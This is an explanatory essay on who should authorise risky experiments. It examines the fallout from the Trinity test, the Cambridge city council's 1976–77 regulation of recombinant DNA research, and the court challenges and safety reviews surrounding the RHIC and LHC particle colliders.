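The danger from radioactive dust was much less speculative. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, two Los Alamos scientists, warned before the test of a "definite danger" that contaminated dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They estimated that someone in the area could receive about 22 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) in the hours after the explosion. The accepted limit at the time was 0.1 roentgens a day. Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people had believed them.

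Captain James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, took General Groves a plan for radiation monitoring and evacuation. Groves feared that an evacuation would attract the press and expose the project, and by Nolan's account he asked whether Nolan was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. He eventually agreed to the plan, partly to protect the government against lawsuits. Nolan had proposed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a rule that the army would evacuate people only if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens.

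Nobody told the residents about the test beforehand, but the army stationed about 140 men near the village of Bingham with tents, vehicles and enough supplies to keep 450 people for two days. It also had a press release ready that blamed any evacuation on gas shells in an exploding ammunition dump.

The cloud from the explosion drifted north-east. Arthur Breslow, one of the radiation monitors, had forgotten his respirator and drove through the dust with the windows shut, breathing through a slice of bread. The readings rose quickly and then fell, and the army evacuated no one. Stafford Warren, the project's senior doctor, wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape." He told Groves a few days after the test that the dust had been a very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long, and advised that future tests should have no population within 150 miles.

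The planners had overlooked some of the people living closest to the danger. The Ratliffs, a couple and their grandson, had a ranch near a canyon where the fallout was heavy. Louis Hempelmann, who directed medical affairs at Los Alamos, estimated that they received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the limit for that period was 1.4. Rain had also washed radioactive material into their drinking water. Mr Ratliff remembered the ground and fence posts looking frosted for days. Hempelmann's staff visited several times and found the family in excellent health, but apparently never mentioned a risk. The monitors took no readings near a girls' camp at Ruidoso or the Mescalero Apache reservation.

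Ranchers noticed burns on their cattle, and the army bought 75 of the worst-affected animals for study. Many years later Hempelmann admitted that a few people had probably been overexposed. "They couldn't prove it and we couldn't prove it," he said, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

The harm is still difficult to prove. A 2010 study for the Centers for Disease Control found that radiation in some public areas had reached 10,000 times the level allowed today, but could not determine how many people were harmed. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, and 0.3% of all their cancers. The thyroid is especially vulnerable because it absorbs radioactive iodine. These percentages are projections from estimated doses, so they cannot show whether the test caused a particular person's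 illness.

When Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 to pay people made ill by nuclear testing, it left out those living downwind of Trinity. Yet a study cited by the National Security Archive found that 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties had received more fallout than counties elsewhere that the act covered. The Senate later passed a bill to include the people downwind of Trinity, but as of July 2024 House Speaker Mike Johnson was preventing a vote. Congress extended the act to New Mexico in a large tax and spending law in July 2025, when anyone who had been an adult in 1945 was close to a hundred. People who lived in the state during the testing years and developed one of the listed cancers can now claim $100,000, as can some surviving relatives.

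### Who had the right to decide

The test had legal authority. The president commanded the armed forces in wartime, the army ran the project, and Congress had voted the money, although only a handful of its leaders knew what it was for. No law required anyone outside the project to approve the explosion.

There was good reason to trust the physicists on the narrow question of whether air can burn. They understood nuclear reactions better than any legislature could have, so Joseph Raz's argument for deferring to better-informed authorities fits the case well. But the people checking the danger were also building the bomb, which weakens the argument. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist from another field, raised a related concern in March 1946, before the navy's planned tests at sea. He wrote to Bethe that to an outsider, any argument for running even the slightest risk of such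 a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He expected a public reaction against science if people learned that the case for safety had been flimsy.

Bethe (1946) was already answering the public that month in the *Bulletin*, where he noted "much public discussion" of whether a bomb could start a chain reaction in the air and called the concern "very well taken". People could examine the reasoning, at least in outline, only after the first three bombs had exploded.

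In Michigan, Compton and Oppenheimer had decided to continue because Germany might get the bomb first. Germany surrendered ten weeks before Trinity. The war with Japan remained a serious reason to test the weapon, but it was a different reason. How much risk either reason justified was not a question of physics, and the two scientists had no special standing to answer it on behalf of the world.

There was a case for keeping the fallout secret, since a public warning in July 1945 could have revealed the bomb to Japan. But the army had already written a cover story for moving people out after the explosion, and it could have used a similar one to move the nearest families beforehand, though that might have drawn reporters, as Groves feared. Once the attack on Hiroshima was announced on 6 August, the need to hide the bomb's existence could no longer justify keeping the Ratliffs uninformed, and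 Hempelmann was still visiting them in November.

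## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts: a city council decides, 1976 to 1977

Ranchers near the Trinity site first learned of the 1945 experiment when the bomb exploded. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard about risky recombinant DNA research before the laboratory for it was built. Their city council called a halt and asked a panel of local people whether the work was safe. The panel approved it on stricter conditions than the federal government had set, and the council made those conditions law.

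### Foreign genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. By the early 1970s they had enzymes that cut DNA and left "sticky ends", which join readily to other fragments. A researcher could put a frog gene into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. This promised a better understanding of genes, and perhaps bacteria that could make insulin. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that scientists in most laboratories used a strain called K12, which they believed could no longer live outside the laboratory. Microbiologists feared that altered K12 might come into contact with wild strains in a person's gut and pass on a harmful gene. A laboratory worker might then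 carry a new disease home before anyone recognised it.

### The scientists' own moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus could turn human cells cancerous in a dish. Microbiologists urged Berg to call off the experiment, and early in 1972 he did. Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University later explained that many people in the new field had been slow to see the danger because most of them had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology. They did not know the usual procedures for protecting themselves from infection, he said, let alone the public.

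In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories around the world to put off the most worrying experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. No law required anyone to comply, but the leading experimenters did. They stopped before anybody was known to have fallen ill, unlike the makers of leaded petrol, who had suspended sales only after workers died.

They met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume. About 140 scientists attended, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025). Berg chaired the organising committee, and the National Research Council lists David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a committee member. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, notes that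 critics objected to the lack of public participation and that the organisers eventually let in some of the press.

The scientists discussed accidents, but the organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The participants concluded that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that a few were too dangerous to attempt yet. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars who study science have long criticised Asilomar as insular. A wider agenda might have prevented any agreement, but people who had gathered to restart their research were unlikely to ask whether anyone should be doing it.

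The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that pays for most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | The same, with limited access and more care over airborne droplets |
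| P3 | Controlled entry, warning signs, and low air pressure in the room or at least in the work cabinets, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | All of this plus air locks, showers, a change of clothes, and treatment of waste and outgoing air |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using a host too weak to survive if it escaped. At the level called EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory.

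Park and Thacher (1977) complained in *Dealing With Experts* that most members of the panel behind the guidelines already used the technique or planned to. The article appeared in *Science for the People*, the magazine of a group of radical scientists, but readers need not share their politics to see the problem. NIH both funded the research and wrote its rules, and the rules did not bind private companies.

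### The council votes for a halt

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in its Biological Laboratories, a building about fifty years old. A city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, went to a university meeting about the plan, and on 8 June 1976 the *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, he called a public hearing and warned in a press release that a tiny microorganism could be as destructive as "a full scale monster".

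The hearing took place on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. In the extract that survives in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to avoid unexplained abbreviations ("refrain from using the alphabet") because most people in the room were not scientists. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that people asked the scientists whether there was zero risk and reacted badly to answers about probability. Protesters outside carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation".

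At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and agreed to set up a review board. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) welcomed the vote but complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides. It also pointed out that experiments at lower levels would continue with almost no physical barriers, so if NIH had misjudged their danger, residents might face more risk from them than from the work the council had stopped.

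Accounts differ on how long the moratorium lasted. The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, once described it as six months that stretched into nine. But Strike reported at the time, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*, that the council unanimously added three months to the original three in the autumn, for a total of six months that would have ended in early January 1977. In February, the Crimson described the moratorium as over only after the council passed its new law on the 7th, so in practice it lasted seven months.

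The halt delayed very little research. MIT's laboratories had been ready since late December and Harvard's would not be finished until June, so MIT lost about six weeks and Harvard lost no time, unless the dispute had slowed construction. The scientists also cooperated. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist and a leading supporter of the research, told Strike that he was "fully sympathetic" with the extension. Since the universities complied, no court had to decide whether the council could have forced them to stop.

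### Choosing people who had not taken sides

The city manager, James Sullivan, was responsible for appointing the board. In a memo to the council dated 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two suggestions. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted scientists because the subject was complex. Sullivan replied that the city had the problem only because scientists disagreed, and that he would struggle to find a knowledgeable scientist without preconceived views. He also mentioned public concern about scientists controlling experiments in which they had an interest.

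Instead he approached residents from different parts of the city. He named nine members in his memo: the commissioner of health and hospitals, Francis Comunale, as chairman; a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, as his deputy; a former councillor; a structural engineer; a nun who worked for a hospital; a nurse and social worker; a member of a neighbourhood committee; an infectious disease doctor; and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did genetic research, but several knew a lot about public health.

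The board had eight voting members, four men and four women, though later accounts give it seven, eight or nine members. Sullivan appointed nine, but Park and Thacher report that Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. The memo had asked the board to advise the commissioner of health, and Comunale held that post, so he would have been advising himself. Hayes took over as chairman. The Harvard Crimson also called the board an eight-person committee in January 1977, and Park and Thacher say the sexes were equally represented. Cambridge Day's figure of seven appears to be a mistake.

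The board had no power to forbid anything. It could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' safety committees, and it could hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Its task was to consider whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. Its remit did not include the broader question of whether anyone should be redesigning living things.

### Seventy-five hours of testimony

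The members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, including NIH officials, well-known supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. They also visited MIT, where the biologist Phillip Sharp explained what he and his colleagues planned to do. Cambridge Day compares the board to a jury because it listened to both sides and then deliberated for about 25 hours in all.

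Its report, dated 21 December 1976, unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with further safeguards. It also urged the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could look for illnesses that develop slowly. The members wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify putting the public at risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

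The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everybody in the city, including private firms, and added the following conditions:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its laboratory staff.
- Its safety committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve.
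- Every P3 experiment had to use a host weakened to at least the EK2 level, and the city banned anything that NIH classed as more hazardous than this combination.
- Researchers had to check that their bacterial strain was pure and test the altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect the bacteria in their workers' intestines and report unusual illnesses to the city.
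- P2 and P3 laboratories had to be effectively free of rodents and insects. George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning Harvard biologist who opposed the plan, had complained that ants infested the Biological Laboratories and that nobody could get rid of them.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. This replaced self-regulation with something close to prior approval for work inside the city.

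The councillors agreed less than their nine-to-none vote suggests. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci first proposed a complete ban and lost. He then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Park and Thacher describe a proposed ban failing by six to five, which is impossible in a council of nine.

Vellucci also wanted Harvard and MIT to pay for the new committee, which he estimated would cost $11,000 to $24,000 a year. Another councillor, Francis Duehay, suggested that an institution paying for its own regulation would have a conflict of interest.

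### Could lay people judge the science?

Some scientists disliked the whole procedure. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed a research institute and sat on NIH's advisory committee, feared "brush fires" if communities took part in decisions about biological hazards. He thought that if non-scientists could question this work, they would go on to question everything else.

Joseph Raz's argument for deferring to experts gives this complaint some support. Whether K12 can survive in the gut is a question of fact, and a structural engineer has no special insight into it. Sullivan even assigned the board the factual question and excluded the question of values, on which ordinary citizens have a much stronger claim to be heard.

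The board looked for places where the experts' reassurance depended on things nobody had checked, rather than trying to work out the biology itself. Krimsky wrote afterwards that supporters had argued from analogy and very little data, and that some members doubted whether the results of tests under ideal conditions would hold in everyday use. The board's additional conditions follow from these doubts. For example, if safety depends on using a weak strain, someone should check that the strain in the flask is the right one, and non-experts can ask for that check.

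Krimsky had sat on the board he was praising, so his account needs some independent support. A little comes from The Harvard Crimson, which reported that Wald and Meselson both praised the board's work, although they had publicly debated each other over the research.

The board's conclusion was close to what NIH had wanted, perhaps because the members understood the evidence, or perhaps because they deferred to the more impressive witnesses. Cambridge Day says that supporters of the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. Another city manager could have packed the board, and Park and Thacher thought that its success depended on an official who happened to choose well. They also thought that no such committee could have strayed far from a moderate position.

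### Should a city govern research?

An escaped microbe could have spread to Boston, just across the river, whose residents had no vote in Cambridge. A local ban is also easy to evade. Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through the council, said that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. This is a small version of the unilateralist's curse, because the most permissive town decides for the whole region whether the research goes ahead.

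Another objection is that politicians should not decide what scholars may study. This is a good reason to reject Vellucci's ban, but a weaker one to reject the ordinance, which restricted laboratory methods and left people free to think and publish. The council put the new rules in the part of the city code on health and housing, and it is reasonable for a city to inspect laboratories when it can already close dirty restaurants.

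The city was also better suited to decide than its critics allowed. If an experiment had gone wrong, laboratory workers and their neighbours would probably have been the first to fall ill, and no national law protected them. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none. According to Cambridge Day, eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research. More recently, city councils have intervened in outdoor trials of solar geoengineering. Even so, the Cambridge council had the right to accept a risk only for Cambridge, not for Boston or Belmont.

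### What the biotechnology boom proves

Defenders of the ordinance often point to the industry that grew under it. In 1981 the council extended its regulations to commercial work. Vellucci cast the only vote against, and told The Harvard Crimson that DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people. Biogen, a Swiss company that Sharp had helped to found, opened a laboratory there in 1982. *From Controversy to Cure* recounts that Vellucci came to cut the ribbon and declared that he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes". According to Cambridge Day, 130 biotechnology companies held permits for biological research in the city by 2026.

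In *Consensus from Controversy* (2008), Feldman and Lowe argue that Cambridge's ordinance, then the most restrictive of its kind in the country, unexpectedly created a good environment for business. The historian Robin Scheffler suggests in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) that settled rules reassured lenders. Investors would pay for an exciting discovery, but a banker lending money for a factory wanted to know that it would still have its permits in ten years. When Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen's officials reminded the city to put them back.

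This is good evidence that strict local rules need not drive an industry away, but it does not show that they attracted one. Lipson and Chalfen (2000), who were health officials in the city, wrote in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* that many laboratories came because of Harvard and MIT, and that many other firms grew directly out of the two universities. Scheffler also stresses the supply of local talent. In California, some firms at first looked for places with fewer rules, and the San Francisco area still became a major centre of the industry. We cannot know how the industry in Cambridge would have developed without the ordinance, so how much credit the ordinance deserves is a matter of judgement.

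Commercial success also does not show that the research was safe or that the council had the right to permit it. Better evidence of safety is that, as Cambridge Day reports, no public health crisis from recombinant research is known to have occurred anywhere. Some of the board's precautions were probably unnecessary, but they cost little, and nobody in 1976 had the fifty years of experience that now makes them look excessive.

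### Asilomar fifty years later

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for an anniversary meeting, this time with policymakers, industry experts and artists. Participants drafted "entreaties", or appeals, about how to govern biotechnology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* explains that each accepted entreaty needed the endorsement of at least 10% of attendees. That is a low threshold even among attendees, and it does not measure what people elsewhere wanted.

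One participant, writing for North Carolina State University, said that scientific language often alienated the people it was supposed to serve, much as Vellucci had complained in 1976. The participant also mentioned a proposal for a bioethics commission that would include a wider range of people in its deliberations.

GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which campaign groups, scientists and academics outside the meeting went further, challenging the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce. The organisers could fairly answer that an unelected conference may still offer advice. The Cambridge board was also unelected, but it reported to councillors whom residents could vote out.

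## Particle colliders: courts asked to stop an experiment

A particle collider speeds up parts of atoms and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. From 1999, a few people asked courts to stop new colliders because they feared the machines might destroy the Earth. No court halted a collider, although Cambridge's council had been able to halt work at Harvard and MIT. Most of the judges never ruled on whether the fear was reasonable.

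The cases concerned two colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) occupies a 27-kilometre ring tunnel under the French-Swiss border and belongs to CERN, a laboratory run jointly by European governments. CERN built it to collide protons with seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider, and first sent a beam around it on 10 September 2008.

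### Three feared disasters and the evidence from space

Critics worried about three possibilities:

- A collision might create a strangelet, a lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack, which could convert every nucleus it met until nothing else was left of the planet.
- A collision might create a microscopic black hole that did not evaporate, as physicists expected, but sank into the Earth and swallowed it.
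- If empty space is not in its most stable state, a collision might cause "vacuum decay", a change to a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Fears about RHIC became widely known in the summer of 1999, when *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven and the physicist Frank Wilczek replied. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) that Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", which only led to more questions from reporters.

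The physicists' main answer was that such collisions were already happening in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with more energy than any collider can supply. According to a brochure from KIT, a German technical university, it would take about a million LHC programmes to match the collisions that cosmic rays have caused on Earth alone.

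Cosmic rays are an imperfect comparison for collider beams. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies onward and may break up or pass straight through the Earth. When two beams collide head-on, some of the products may move slowly enough to stay inside the planet. Physicists therefore also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole. If such black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still see old stars of both kinds.

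### Reviews by the laboratories' own experts

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wilczek, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Busza led one of the experiments planned for RHIC. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the group's report, concluded that well-established physics excluded all three disasters and that there was no reason for delay.

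Jaffe and colleagues gave strangelets the most attention. A dangerous strangelet could arise only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps had a negative charge and so attracted nuclei, and RHIC could produce them. The team considered each condition unlikely. They also calculated that iron nuclei from space had hit iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. For vacuum decay, they relied on an earlier estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had occurred close enough for us to have felt the effects, to which RHIC would add only about 200 billion.

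Three other physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz, estimated the risk from how often stars explode. Strangelets formed in space would eventually drift into new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. Because supernovae are rare, dangerous strangelets must be rare too. The physicists calculated that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was less than 2 in 100 million.

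CERN commissioned its own reviews of the LHC. A study group found no danger in 2003. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated the group's work and confirmed its conclusion. Four of the five physicists who wrote it worked at CERN, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, worked in Moscow.

One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, also wrote a detailed study of black holes with Steven Giddings of the University of California, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They argued in stages, so that each argument would still protect against disaster if the one before it failed:

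1. Several physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Matter would then stop the charged black holes that cosmic rays create, and the Earth's survival would already show that they are harmless.
3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or grow so fast that similar black holes would have destroyed the dense stars.

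These reviewers understood the subject as well as anyone could. But the laboratories had chosen them, and several worked for the laboratory whose machine they were judging. The same problem arose with the atmospheric-ignition calculation at Los Alamos.

### Multiplying a small risk by everyone on Earth

Adrian Kent, the physicist who also examined Compton's supposed limit on the risk from the Trinity test, thought the chance of disaster at RHIC might well be zero. But he disputed the claim that the calculated limits were low enough to be reassuring by themselves. Such a limit is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and the real risk may be far lower.

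Kent multiplied the upper limits on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths. The limit from supernovae gave up to 120 (0.00000002 × 6 billion). The most cautious limit from the Moon's survival, about 1 in 100,000, gave up to 60,000. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders. If people are averse to large losses, as buyers of insurance are, then a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number.

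He then compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any risk above one in a million per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, he estimated that the limit should be 10⁻²², though this depends on guesses about how many people will live over the next billion years.

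In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent objected, and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

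De Rujula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Jaffe and colleagues replied more convincingly that their case did not depend on these limits. Anyone can get around a limit by imagining a particle strange enough to have left no trace in space, but that doesn't make RHIC more likely to produce one. Kent accepted that this position might be defensible, but pointed out that physicists had originally reassured the public with a different argument.

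Some officials at the laboratories considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent didn't see why an unavoidable danger should excuse an avoidable one. He had more sympathy for the argument that discoveries in physics might save lives, but said its supporters should argue that the benefits justified the risk instead of calling the risk negligible.

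He also wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit, and to study the dangers, well before anyone built a machine. At least one safety study has been done that early. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC while it was still a proposal.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

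Jaffe and colleagues could dismiss Kent's multiplication only if their physics was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what follows if it might not be. When experts report that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, they are giving the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

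The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first part of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

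The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each row assumes that the report's estimate of the chance of disaster is one in a billion and that its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
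|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | About 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion | About 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | About 6.5 |

Ord and colleagues had evidence that flawed arguments are common. A study of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but they still make them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

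The supernova argument for RHIC took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far greater than the risk it was supposed to limit.

In 2005, after RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

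Ord and colleagues asked, again as an illustration, what it would take to keep the expected deaths from the LHC below 1,000. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that CERN's report should not settle the question.

They did think Giddings and Mangano were right to give several independent arguments, because a single argument is much more likely to fail than all of them together. Physicists can add that a mistake in a safety report does not make a collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics would not break down in bizarre ways under conditions only slightly different from those already explored. No experiment could pass a safety review without some assumption of this kind.

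This is a strong reply, and it may well justify a figure far below 0.15%. But it does not justify the most confident estimates, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. Johnson reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), for example, that Mangano told an Oxford conference the chance of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰.

### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had already sued over RHIC in 1999, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. They relied on a law that requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September, sixteen days after the machine started. She held in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) that American involvement was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid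 $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. The court therefore had no jurisdiction.

Gillmor accepted that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in the political process. She considered a brief from three scientists, including Wilczek, but did not have to decide whether the collider was safe, because her ruling depended on who paid for it and who controlled it.

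Wagner appealed and lost in 2010 on a different ground: he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. In the ruling, which appears in full in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the three judges explained that a plaintiff must show a credible threat of injury, caused by the defendant, that a court could remedy. They held that a "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. They added that the American government did not control the LHC and that CERN, which did, had never been properly served with the lawsuit, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would have had no effect on the collider.

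The judges called the harm speculative without discussing the safety reports. The fear was probably groundless, but their rule would be hard to satisfy even if the fear were well founded, because the harm from an untried experiment is always somewhat speculative.

The European Court of Human Rights also refused to block the LHC shortly before it started. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* notes that the court postponed its decision on a claim that the experiment violated the right to life.

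A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to use its influence at CERN to limit the LHC to energies that older colliders had already reached. She lost in the lower courts and went to Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010). The court set out the principle that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that an apocalyptic disaster must be "practically excluded" according to current science.

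But the judges dismissed her complaint as inadmissible because she had not plausibly shown that the danger existed. They said that the state did not have to disprove every warning by experiment, and that everyone had to bear some uncertainty beyond the limits of present knowledge. Judging a scientific dispute was the government's job. Courts could check whether it had considered the evidence responsibly, but not replace its assessment with their own.

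The German judges engaged more with the physics than the Americans had. They noted that most scientists thought the disaster impossible, and that even the minority claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. A German court that rejected another attempt in 2012 went a little further, finding no objective reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to *German woman fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2012). So judges considered whether the experts were credible, but no court in these cases heard rival experts and decided for itself whether the collider was safe.

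### Judging the experts instead of the physics

In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) tries to show how a judge could decide such a case fairly. A plaintiff who wants to stop an experiment before a trial asks for a preliminary injunction, and the judge normally weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of going ahead. Johnson thinks this method fails when the possible harm is the end of the world, because almost any probability of it would outweigh the harm of a delay. Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, since each has a stake in the result, either a scientific career or a fear of being killed by a black hole.

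He therefore suggests that the judge examine how the experts reached their conclusion, by asking about four possible weaknesses:

- Could the theory behind the safety argument be defective? A judge who cannot follow string theory can still notice if the reasons for safety keep changing. Wilczek argued in 1999 that colliders could not make black holes, but later theoretical work undermined his assumptions.
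- Could the scientific work contain mistakes? Long calculations that nobody has checked independently deserve less trust.
- Have the people responsible been too credulous, or neglected warnings?
- Could bias or outside influence have affected the result? Johnson notes, for example, that a delay at RHIC might have helped its rival, CERN.

This is more useful than asking whether a fear is speculative, and it resembles the Cambridge review board's search for assurances that nobody had checked. Its weakness is that it measures how far to trust a safety argument, not how dangerous the experiment is. New reasons for safety can also be a good sign. Giddings and Mangano turned to dense stars for an argument that would still work if black holes did not evaporate. A search for bias would find it almost everywhere, since by CERN's count half the world's particle physicists go there for their research.

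A judge who found these weaknesses could order a short delay and an independent review instead of banning the experiment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended having one team argue for safety and another look for flaws, and Ord and colleagues later proposed something similar. A delay would have been expensive but would not have ended the research. An electrical fault shut the LHC down nine days after it started, and repairs took more than a year. But if any country's courts could order a halt, the most cautious judge would decide for everyone, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

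### Who authorised the LHC

The CERN Council, which consists of delegates from the member states, formally approved the LHC in December 1994, though Johnson dates the decision to build it to 1991. There were 20 member states in 2008, all European. Each has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Physicists did not begin to suggest that colliders might produce black holes until a few years after the vote, so the delegates could not have weighed that danger. In 2008, when the machine was nearly ready, a committee of scientists that advises the council endorsed the safety review.

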